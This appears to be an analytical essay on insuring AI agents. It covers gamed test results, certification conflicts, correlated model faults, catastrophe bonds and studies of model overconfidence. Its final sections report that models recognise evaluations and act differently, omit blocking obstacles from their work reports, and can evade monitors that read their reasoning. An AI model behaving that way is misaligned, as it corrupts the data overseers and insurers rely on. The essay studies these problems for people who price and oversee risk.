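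Even when honest outsiders run the tests, the applicant can largely determine the reported figure, most simply by ordering several tests and submitting only the best. Suppose the retailer pays four firms to run 1,000 test refunds each on an agent that fails, on average, twice in 1,000. Even if every firm reports its result accurately, there is an 88% chance that at least one finds no more than one failure, which would support the rate of 1 in 1,000 that the retailer wanted to claim. Trout and colleagues would reward customers for sharing summary scores from their tests. An insurer that did this would need to see every test the customer had ordered.

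An applicant can also choose what to test. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the company decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. If the retailer certified an agent that could only look up orders, an insurer would learn almost nothing from the certificate about the agent that pays refunds. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Some controls can be met with documents alone.

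Zeltser's greater concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would hurt their own company. Weil makes the same argument for insurers. But according to Proeve, the insurer Beazley backs AIUC's policies. In this kind of arrangement the backing insurer normally pays the claims, so AIUC's own losses depend on how the two companies share profits and on whether Beazley would end the arrangement after a bad year.

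Proeve argues more generally that test data is no longer independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. This matters a lot to someone who buys an AI product because it is certified, but less for the premium, since an insurer that pays its own claims has no reason to understate an applicant's risk. The roles of evaluator and insurer conflict when one company earns fees for certifying agents and another bears most of the losses.

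The insured party also controls how much a tester can see. Trout and colleagues accept this and suggest much lower premiums for customers that grant deeper access. Proeve reports that customers often refuse access because they fear the insurer will use the information to reject a claim. Insurers may not want to look either, because a customer could later sue them for negligence if they find a weakness and do nothing about it.

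Sometimes the deployer can't let outsiders test the model, because only the developer can grant access. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises a report on this problem by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected partners, and Gallagher Re warned that insurers can't price a model well if independent evaluators can't test it. An insurer could still use results from the developer or its partners, but the developer would have chosen who ran the tests.

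Even a test that the insured party can't influence may be a poor guide to losses. Gallagher Re notes that leading models now score so highly on some benchmarks that the scores barely distinguish them, with one model at about 98% on a programming test. Rates of false answers also vary with the questions and the tester, and models may behave differently when they detect a test. A test of one customer's agent also doesn't show whether the same fault would affect hundreds of other customers on the same day.

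A large number of tests can also be falsely reassuring. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests average about 417 per risk category. An agent that passed all 417 tests in one category could still have a true failure rate as high as 7 in 1,000, more than three times the refund agent's rate. Even that limit assumes that the tests resemble ordinary work. Adversarial tests are deliberately unusual, so they are better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often customers will encounter them.

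An insurer can avoid many of these problems by choosing the tester itself, drawing test cases at random from the deployer's real work and comparing the results with later claims. This is practical for a retailer that pays an annual premium of $500,000, but not for a small shop that pays $2,000. Gallagher Re puts the cost of running one broad set of benchmarks on a single model at just under $5,000, and a test designed for one company's agent would probably cost more. Unless model providers supply usage data cheaply, small customers will probably keep paying premiums that depend mostly on their size, their industry and their answers to a form.

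## The case that private premiums cannot price the largest AI risks

Independent tests could free an insurer from relying on what its customers say about their agents, but sceptics of AI insurance think a harder problem would remain. A single event could produce more claims than an insurer has money to pay, so it might be unable to sell cover even if it knew the true probability of every failure.

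### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers judge whether they can cover a new kind of risk with criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense them into six conditions:

- Losses happen by chance.
- The insurer can estimate how likely they are and what they will cost.
- One customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely.
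- The largest possible loss has a limit.
- Customers can afford a premium that covers the insurer's costs.
- Customers don't cause the loss on purpose.

An honest self-report helps with half of the second condition, since it gives a probability but not a cost. It does not help with the third or fourth.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied Berliner's nine criteria for insurability to generative AI. According to CSIS, it found that AI failed three, strained five and passed one. CSIS lists the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information among the failures, but is inconsistent about the third, which it gives as the frequency of losses in one passage and their average size in another. To show how much losses vary in size, it contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic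 agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. That range exaggerates the difficulty of estimating an average loss, because an insurer that covers only chatbot errors doesn't have to average them with copyright suits.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that some insurers now advertise cover for false output or for a model that becomes less accurate over time, but three problems fell outside ordinary private insurance. The first is an agent that holds private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out, which makes it easy to trick into leaking the data. That agent needs a better design. The second is a company's deliberate lies about its AI, and insurers have always refused to cover deliberate acts. The third is a fault in a model that many companies share, the only one of the three that Leung and colleagues see as a new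 limit on insurance.

The count of covered threats is an upper limit, because it includes any threat named in an insurer's marketing. Still, it suggests that the sceptics' case is much stronger for shared faults than for one agent's mistakes.

### The spread of AI exclusions

Many insurers have asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information, a technology news site, that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of these requests. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. One filing by W.R. Berkley, which the Financial Times first reported, bars claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleges that AI was involved. Approval allows insurers to exclude AI but doesn't require them to. AIG has approval and says it has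 no current plans to use it.

CSIS also reproduces a Geneva Association table, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, that sets 14 AI risks against eight types of corporate policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. Most losses belong under only one or two types of policy, whatever causes them, so the number of exclusions doesn't by itself show that insurers are retreating, as CSIS suggests it does. An employment policy, for instance, doesn't cover patent claims. If each of the 14 risks fitted one or two types of policy, 14 to 28 combinations would be open without any retreat, and the table marks 22 as limited or available.

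The shortage of cover is clearer for developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic paid in one settlement. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the newspaper that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. An honest estimate of the average failure rate wouldn't remove that worry, because an average doesn't show how many losses could happen together.

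Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will learn to price the largest AI risks as the market matures, because they think cyber insurers mostly haven't learned to price cyber risks. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow, hoping that insurers would discover which defences worked and give discounts to customers who used them. But many insurers kept to questionnaires, partly because customers who disliked intrusive checks could go to a rival. After an attack, the insurers' lawyers sometimes didn't want anyone to record which defences had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained the record. Insurers therefore couldn't always learn from their own claims.

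The threat also kept changing. Ransomware claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. A customer could have described its defences accurately in 2018 and still have paid far too little, because the insurer misjudged what attackers would do next. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may do well where accidents are frequent and visible, as with driverless cars. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers.

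### One fault, many claims

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers like the one in the refund example, and all their agents run on the same model. In most years their failures are independent. With probability q, however, a fault in the shared model raises everyone's losses in the same year. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim falls towards

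q(1 − q)(M₁ − M₀)²

and no further. M₁ is the mean claim in a year with the shared fault, and M₀ is the mean claim in an ordinary year.

With enough customers, chance differences between them cancel out, and the average claim is close to either M₀ or M₁. The long-run mean lies a fraction q of the way from M₀ to M₁. So the average claim is q(M₁ − M₀) below the mean with probability 1 − q, and (1 − q)(M₁ − M₀) above it with probability q. Squaring each distance, weighting it by its probability and adding the results gives the formula. The number of customers doesn't appear in it, so selling more policies can't reduce this part of the risk.

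Compare two models with the same average failure rate. As before, each retailer handles 100,000 refunds a year and loses $2,000 per failure.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 in an ordinary year | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of a shared fault in a year | None | 1 in 100 |
| Failures per 1,000 in a year with the fault | – | 101 |
| Long-run average failures per 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected loss per retailer | $400,000 | $400,000 |
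| Standard deviation of the average claim | About $900 | About $2 million |
| Total claims in a bad year | About $400 million | $20.2 billion |

A developer that honestly reported its long-run average would give the same figure for both models. At $500,000 per retailer, the insurer collects $500 million. With model A, this premium income covers the claims almost every year. With model B, the insurer has $300 million left over in 99 years out of 100 and is short by $19.7 billion in the remaining year. If the capital to cover that shortfall cost 5% a year, each retailer would have to pay another $985,000, more than twice its expected loss.

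Past claims would mislead the insurer too. Model B has a 90% chance of going ten years without the fault, and during that time it would look twice as reliable as model A. An insurer that adjusted premiums to each customer's claims record would give model B's users a discount.

To price model B properly, the insurer needs to know how likely the fault is, how much damage it would do and which customers it would harm. The developer may know no more than the insurer about how likely the fault is, since it would probably fix any fault it could foresee.

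If the insurer spread its customers evenly over three models with unrelated faults, each like model B's, the standard deviation would fall to about $1.15 million, which is still almost three times the expected loss. The insurer couldn't diversify much further, because three companies supply most of the models that businesses use.

Catching the fault quickly would help much more. If the retailers switched off their agents after a week, each retailer's extra loss would drop from $20 million to about $385,000. Shared faults are therefore most dangerous when they do their damage immediately, as when agents delete databases, or when nobody notices them for months. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop for such losses. Limits and exclusions protect the insurer by leaving the loss with its customers.

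### What a developer stands to lose

The retailers would recover little from the developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other developers have similar terms, though several protect customers against intellectual property claims. If a retailer pays $100,000 a year for the model, it could recover at most $100,000 of a $20.2 million loss, so a developer that had understated the risk would bear little of the loss.

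These caps apply to customers who signed the contract. When a catastrophe harms other people, the developer can pay no more than it owns. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing even more harm. A developer with $20 billion loses all of it whether it causes $20 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Such a developer saves more in premium by understating the probability than it risks in penalties, as the earlier example of a $10 billion loss showed.

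A company also has no reason to insure itself against damages it will never have to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly argued to a California working group on AI policy that insurance probably won't work without liability.

Trout's 2025 paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that judgment-proof developers, meaning those unable to pay the damages they owe, are not the main problem. Its test is whether a developer could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, while several start-ups might not. The paper adds that the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets, which gives them more reason to be careful. But a disaster could cost far more than $20 billion. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, which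 no developer could pay. Trout's 2024 proposal would have the government charge the fee for losses on this scale.

Developers may also expect the government to rescue them or compensate their victims, which economists call charity hazard. Suppose a policy would pay $5 billion after a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, so the expected annual payout is $5 million. A developer that thinks there is an 80% chance the government would pay will value the policy at about $1 million. The insurer has to charge more than $5 million, because it must pay whether or not the government does.

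The strength of this effect is uncertain. Trout notes that the public seems to have shown little charity toward the companies behind the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and that voters who blamed AI companies for a disaster might demand strict rules rather than a rescue. An explicit government promise can even increase private cover, as it did in the American nuclear and terrorism schemes, where private insurance grew after the government agreed to back it.

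### When insurance reduces harm

Trout agrees with the sceptics that insurance by itself weakens care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance can still reduce harm overall if companies were already taking too little care and the insurer corrects more carelessness than its policy causes. Frontier developers seem to meet the first condition because they are racing for market share, rivals can copy their safety research, and one company's accident could turn the public against all of them.

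Whether the second condition holds depends on the market. Insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they have a few large customers and a single claim could ruin the insurer. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers do much less for small customers, and they struggle when claims arrive decades later, as happened with asbestos. They may also find it cheaper to help a customer avoid blame than to prevent the harm, so Trout favours rules that make developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of negligence.

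Research on pollution insurance fits this account. Studies found that insurance sometimes increased harm from small, frequent pollution and at best reduced it slightly. It appears to have reduced harm from rare, severe accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. This conflicts less with Schwarcz and Wolff than it seems to, because insurers pay close attention to catastrophes they have agreed to cover but usually exclude catastrophes when they have the choice.

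In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and having the government require catastrophe cover if they don't. Members would pay for each other's accidents, so each would have a reason to challenge a rival's low estimate of its own risk, and they would have the technical knowledge to do it. But five developers that use similar methods can't spread the cost of a disaster the way thousands of homeowners spread the cost of fires. Trout accepts that pooling does little for such risks and values the mutual for the extra monitoring instead.

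Trout also gives an example of insurers pricing a rare danger well. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about every 400 reactor years, which proved right to within a factor of ten. The latest government report at the time put the rate at one in 20,000. But at the insurers' rate, a hundred reactors would have a serious incident about every four years, so experience could soon show which estimate was better. Experience could not provide that check for an AI disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. Insurers have also missed dangers completely. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped or sharply limited their terrorism cover.

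According to Trout, even crude premiums can do some good because they affect how much of a risky activity companies undertake. The retailer's $500,000 premium comes to $5 per refund. Suppose an insurer charges every retailer this rate because it can't judge their safeguards, and the failures hurt other people who rarely sue. A retailer that saves $3 per refund by using an agent would use it if it had no insurance, although each refund causes $4 of expected harm. If the law required it to buy cover at $5 per refund, it would stop using the agent. The same premium wouldn't encourage retailers to take more care, since one that halved its failures would get no discount.

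Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance also casts doubt on whether premiums would discourage firms from using AI more. If premiums depend on revenue and industry, a retailer that doubles its use of the agent without increasing its revenue pays nothing extra. Trout's argument works only if insurers measure use directly, such as by counting the refunds the agent handles. It also requires the average price to be roughly right, and nobody knows what that price should be for catastrophes.

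### Letting investors set the price

Investors might take on risks that insurers refuse. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets as collateral. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like a premium. If a disaster defined in the contract occurs, the investors lose some or all of the collateral, which pays for the damage. Because the collateral is set aside from the start, this part of the compensation doesn't depend on whether the developer is solvent.

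The contract has to define the trigger, the event that releases the collateral. Using a court award as the trigger would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, would be quicker to establish but might not match the actual harm. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about who was to blame, but careful developers would help pay for losses caused by careless ones. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, for example by setting the money aside after a technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

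The coupon starts from the share of their money that investors expect to lose each year, and adds a multiple of that share as their reward for taking the risk:

coupon = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. The coupon would also include a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety, so safer developers would pay less. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. That is a small amount for a catastrophe, given that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion.

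If investors thought the risk was higher than 2%, they would demand a higher coupon, and the market's estimate could replace the developer's. But it would be hard to infer a probability from the coupon. A 12% coupon fits an expected loss of 2% with a multiple of 5, or an expected loss of 4% with a multiple of 2, and past catastrophe bonds have had multiples across this range. Shares in AI companies would probably fall after a disaster, so investors might demand a higher coupon on a bond that would lose money at the same time, even if they thought the disaster unlikely. AI Frontiers says that unsold bonds would signal a higher risk than developers had assumed, but unsold bonds might only show that investors disliked the timing of the potential loss.

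The coupon would also be a very poor measure of how bad a disaster could be. Once the damage exceeds the collateral, investors lose the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. They would demand no extra return for the risk of human extinction, because none of them would be alive to bear the loss.

An AI developer that sells catastrophe bonds sees test results that investors don't, and it can cut back on safety after the sale. Investors in hurricane bonds don't face these problems, because the issuer can't hide or prevent a hurricane. A developer that privately put its expected loss at 5% would find a 12% coupon cheap, while one that put it at 0.5% would be paying 24 times its expected loss, so the riskier developer would be keener to issue the bonds. Requiring every developer to issue them would solve this selection problem, but investors would still know less than the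 developers did.

One advantage of relying on investors is that they lose money if they are too optimistic. They could probably correct for a developer's overconfidence, especially if they could compare several developers, but not for a danger that the developer had found and kept secret. The safety index should help with this, and AI Frontiers would require developers to publish risk data and accept outside audits. But if developers chose and paid the people who compile the index, Weil's objection to verifiers hired by developers would apply to the index too, and investors would be setting their price from scores that were too generous.

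## Whether AI models can predict their own failures

For everyday tasks, unlike catastrophes, an insurer can ask a model how likely it is to fail, let it try, and count the failures. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2025, mostly on software work. The results offer early evidence on whether insurers should use a model's stated confidence to set premiums.

### The average price and the ranking

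Suppose an insurer pays $1,000 for each failed task. Half of a deployer's tasks fail 5% of the time and the other half fail 15% of the time, so the insurer pays an average of $50 per task on the first half and $150 on the second. A model that estimates a 10% risk for every task is perfectly calibrated, and a premium of $100 per task covers the claims if the deployer insures every task. But a deployer that knows which tasks are harder can insure only those, and the insurer then loses an average of $50 per task.

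A second model's risk estimates are 1% for the easy tasks and 2% for the hard ones. An insurer that used these estimates unadjusted would collect $10 and $20, which is far too little, but after recalibrating them, it could charge the right price for each type of task. The second model is therefore more useful to an insurer, even though its estimates are much less accurate.

Actuaries similarly distinguish calibration from ranking. *Model selection with Gini indices under auto-calibration* (2022) describes calibration in insurance as a requirement that each group of customers paying the same price should cover its own claims on average. If half of customers average $50 in claims and the other half $150, charging everyone $100 meets this requirement as long as everyone buys, and so does charging each half its own average. Insurers therefore need a second measure for how well prices rank customers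 by risk. They often use the Gini score, which depends only on the order of the prices (*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, 2026), so it would not change if every premium were ten times too low.

Studies of AI models usually measure ranking by AUROC. To see what a given AUROC is worth to an insurer, suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks would fail and the insurer pays to review the 200 tasks with the highest stated risk. Each review costs $80, the figure Xu and colleagues used for coding tasks, and prevents the loss if the task would have failed.

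| AUROC | Failures among the 200 reviewed tasks | Saving after the cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | $4,000 |
| 0.6 | 30 | $14,000 |
| 0.7 | 42 | $26,000 |
| 0.8 | 57 | $41,000 |
| 0.9 | 76 | $60,000 |

These figures assume that the risk scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width. Using scores with an AUROC of 0.6 to choose which tasks to review catches more failures than choosing at random, but it still leaves 70 of the 100 failures among the tasks that nobody reviews.

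### One hundred software tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of realistic software problems. The tasks required changes to an average of 107 lines of code in about four files. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success after reading the task and the existing code but before the work began, at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished code. The copy could read files but couldn't run the tests.

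All three models were far too confident about the work they had finished. The last two columns show what would happen to an insurer that relied on their estimates and paid $1,000 for each failed task.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Premium per task | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | $270 | $650 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | $230 | $780 |
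| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | $390 | $730 |

The insurer would have done better to ignore the estimates and base each model's premium on its average. Under Brier's rule, where a lower score is better, an estimate of 35% for every GPT-5.2-Codex task would have scored 0.23, while the model's own estimates of its finished work scored 0.40. For each of the three models, neither the estimates made before the work nor those made after it scored better than using the model's average for every task.

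The estimates were also weak at ranking successes above failures. Before the work, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, and after it, 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. These numbers are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and the 95% interval for Claude's 0.64 runs from 0.49 to 0.78. Still, it is surprising that seeing the finished code didn't help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work and correctly identified the main danger, a setting whose exact name the agent might not know. After the work, it estimated 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed.

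Estimates made during the work gave no better warning of failure. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. The estimate fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so an insurer that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped many tasks that were going to succeed. Only Gemini's ranking improved during the work, from 0.49 to 0.64.

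Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This lowered predicted success by 13 to 15 percentage points and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by the same amount on good and bad code, so an insurer could get the same effect by subtracting a fixed amount from each estimate. The prompt cut the model's calibration error (the average gap between stated and actual success rates) from 0.42 to 0.30, while fitting a simple curve to past outcomes cut it to 0.01. Like any recalibration of this kind, the curve did not change the ranking of the estimates.

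The bug prompt lowered the other two models' estimates more on failures than on successes. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. Chance could explain both increases, but the prompt costs so little compared with a $1,000 failure that an insurer would probably want to try it.

An insurer shouldn't treat a second model's agreement as independent evidence, because the models often agreed on wrong predictions. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With the bug prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

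### Whether newer models do better

Developers have since replaced all three models, but earlier work gave little reason to expect that newer models would rank their tasks better. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. The ranking improved with general ability among Claude models but not among GPT or Llama models.

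Barkan and colleagues also tested models with hypothetical money. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, which paid $1 for a working program and cost $1 for a faulty one. They chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost every contract and made about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after a few failures and made a profit, although its AUROC did not improve. It could already rank the tasks by its chance of success to some extent, but it had been accepting too many of them. An insurer can make the same correction by setting its own threshold for stated confidence.

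The models made decisions consistent with the probabilities they stated, which suggests their overconfidence was a mistake and not a tactic for winning contracts. That is reassuring for an insurer, but the experiment did not test models trained to earn a discount.

The way an insurer asks for the estimate also matters. Two studies of longer tasks got opposite results. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent and found that Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that was watching the agent and found that Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell. The studies also used different models, so the method may not be the only reason for the difference. A contract based on stated confidence would have to specify which copy gives the estimate, when it gives it and what question it answers.

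More recent results are mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had improved on customer service tasks, which included refunds, but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The customer service result is encouraging for an insurer of the refund agent, but it is based on only 26 tasks. They dropped the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. With those tasks included, the models looked less well calibrated, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. An insurer that recorded failures carelessly would misjudge a model's calibration in the same way.

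Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. If each failure cost $1,000, an insurer relying on these predictions would have charged $120 per attempt for either model, but the expected loss was about $190 for GLM-5.2 and $1,000 for Qwen3.5-9B. The insurer therefore has to recalibrate each model's predictions separately and be sure which model the deployer is using.

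Recalibration can also become inaccurate when the work changes. On the harder of the two sets of tasks, all three models predicted lower success rates, but their actual rates fell further. The extra error was only 2 to 3 percentage points. It could be larger if a deployer moves an agent from routine work to something quite different.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, the most recent model in these studies, to list open geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and then to solve them. Its average estimate for the 87 problems that remained after checks was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine. It still tended to give higher estimates to the problems it solved, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems with the highest estimates, compared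 with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

Part of this overconfidence probably comes from letting the model choose the problems, because those it rates as solvable will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated. A premium discount for high confidence would have the same effect, because deployers would buy more cover for tasks where the model's confidence was too high. An insurer that had recalibrated the model's estimates on ordinary tasks would then charge too little.

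On some kinds of work, some models' stated confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones well. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models judged their own progress on robot tasks and stated their confidence in each judgement. The AUROC for this separation ranged from 0.53 to 0.93. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain such differences. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that more reasoning had almost no effect on how much agents overestimated their own scores, while more information about the task reduced the overestimate.

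### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. A wrong guess then costs no more than an admission of ignorance, so this method encourages confident guessing even if no developer is trying to lower a premium. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added Brier's rule to the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

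Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer is correct with probability p, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². That reward rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct.

The logarithmic rule doesn't guarantee this. A model that had a 50% chance of being right and stated 50% confidence would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. A developer that used this rule could end up with a model that failed on purpose and accurately predicted those failures.

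Damani and colleagues trained a small 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several passages. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, with almost no loss of accuracy. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the AUROC was still 0.68, but calibration error was 0.21. If each wrong answer cost $1,000, the premium would be off by about $210 per question on average, compared with $30 on the familiar questions. An insurer could correct this after seeing enough outcomes, but would have none when a new kind of task first appeared.

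An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, while answering a question takes one. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate at every step its chance of eventually completing the task. Training scored each estimate against the final outcome. On recorded attempts at household chores, text games and online shopping, the AUROC of the model's estimates rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

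Much of that ranking was possible without the model's stated confidence. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, and beat the trained model on chores and games. An agent still working after many steps has often gone wrong, and an insurer can count steps in a log. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so training had added some information beyond step number and output length.

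Hathidara also trained the agent while it was doing simulated chores. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in all four versions of the training. Most of this improvement came from the agent learning to state lower confidence. Its average fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, when only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. In the first three steps, where step counts don't help predict the outcome, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

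That improvement came from recognising hard tasks. When the agent tried the same chore several times, training did not make it better at telling which attempts would fail, although it did help in the early steps of text games. An insurer setting a price before work begins needs to know which tasks are hard, but stopping an agent halfway through requires knowing that this particular attempt is going wrong. Hathidara's method may therefore help more with setting prices than with preventing losses.

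The choice of scoring rule made little difference to the ranking of the estimates. Six rules gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on the shopping tasks. One was the linear rule, which can reward false reports. AUROC measures only the order of the estimates, so this result doesn't show that the linear rule is safe for insurance.

Researchers can also estimate the chance of success without asking the model. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested nine combinations of model and task, and in all nine, patterns in the model's internal activity predicted success better than the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Anyone can measure this activity in an open-weight model, but for a closed model, the insurer would need the developer to take the measurements or grant access.

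### Models that recognise a test

Insurers have less and less reason to assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of this awareness in the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

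Suppose the refund agent recognises 41% of test requests as tests and takes more care over them, so that it fails on one in 1,000 of those instead of two. The tester would measure about 1.6 failures in 1,000 overall, and the insurer would expect annual losses of about $318,000 instead of $400,000. If the agent never failed on the requests it recognised, the estimate would drop to $236,000. Running more test requests would narrow the estimate's margin of error but would not correct this bias.

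Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, though. An agent that pays the wrong customer because it can't read a badly scanned form will do so in a test too. Tests are more likely to miss failures that the model could avoid, such as skipping a check or ignoring a limit on its authority. Apollo's samples also came from its own tests, and a model may find a routine refund request much harder to recognise as a test. An insurer can check whether a model behaves differently in tests by comparing its failure rates there with those in real work, provided that someone notices the real failures.

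A model's own account of its work may not help predict its failures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

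Such an omission can make a failure look like a success in the insurer's data. Suppose the refund agent can't open an order file, pays the customer anyway and reports the refund as complete. If a quarter of its 200 annual failures went unnoticed, the insurer would record 150 and recalibrate the model to a rate of 1.5 in 1,000. With a 25% loading, it would charge $375,000 instead of $500,000. If customers later discovered the other 50 failures and claimed for them, the premium would be less than the $400,000 of claims.

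Reading the model's reasoning might expose some omissions, but this check has weakened too. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, mainly when researchers told it to try. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the newer model is better at evasion in some tests. Insurers would be safer relying on bank records and customer complaints to decide which refunds failed.

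### A result that would settle the question

None of these studies used insured work, weighted failures by what they cost, or gave a developer money for a lower stated risk. An insurer could do all three in a trial with a current model. The model would estimate its risk of failure before each task, and the premium would depend on that estimate, so any incentive to understate the risk would be present from the start. Someone other than the deployer would decide which tasks failed and how much each failure cost.

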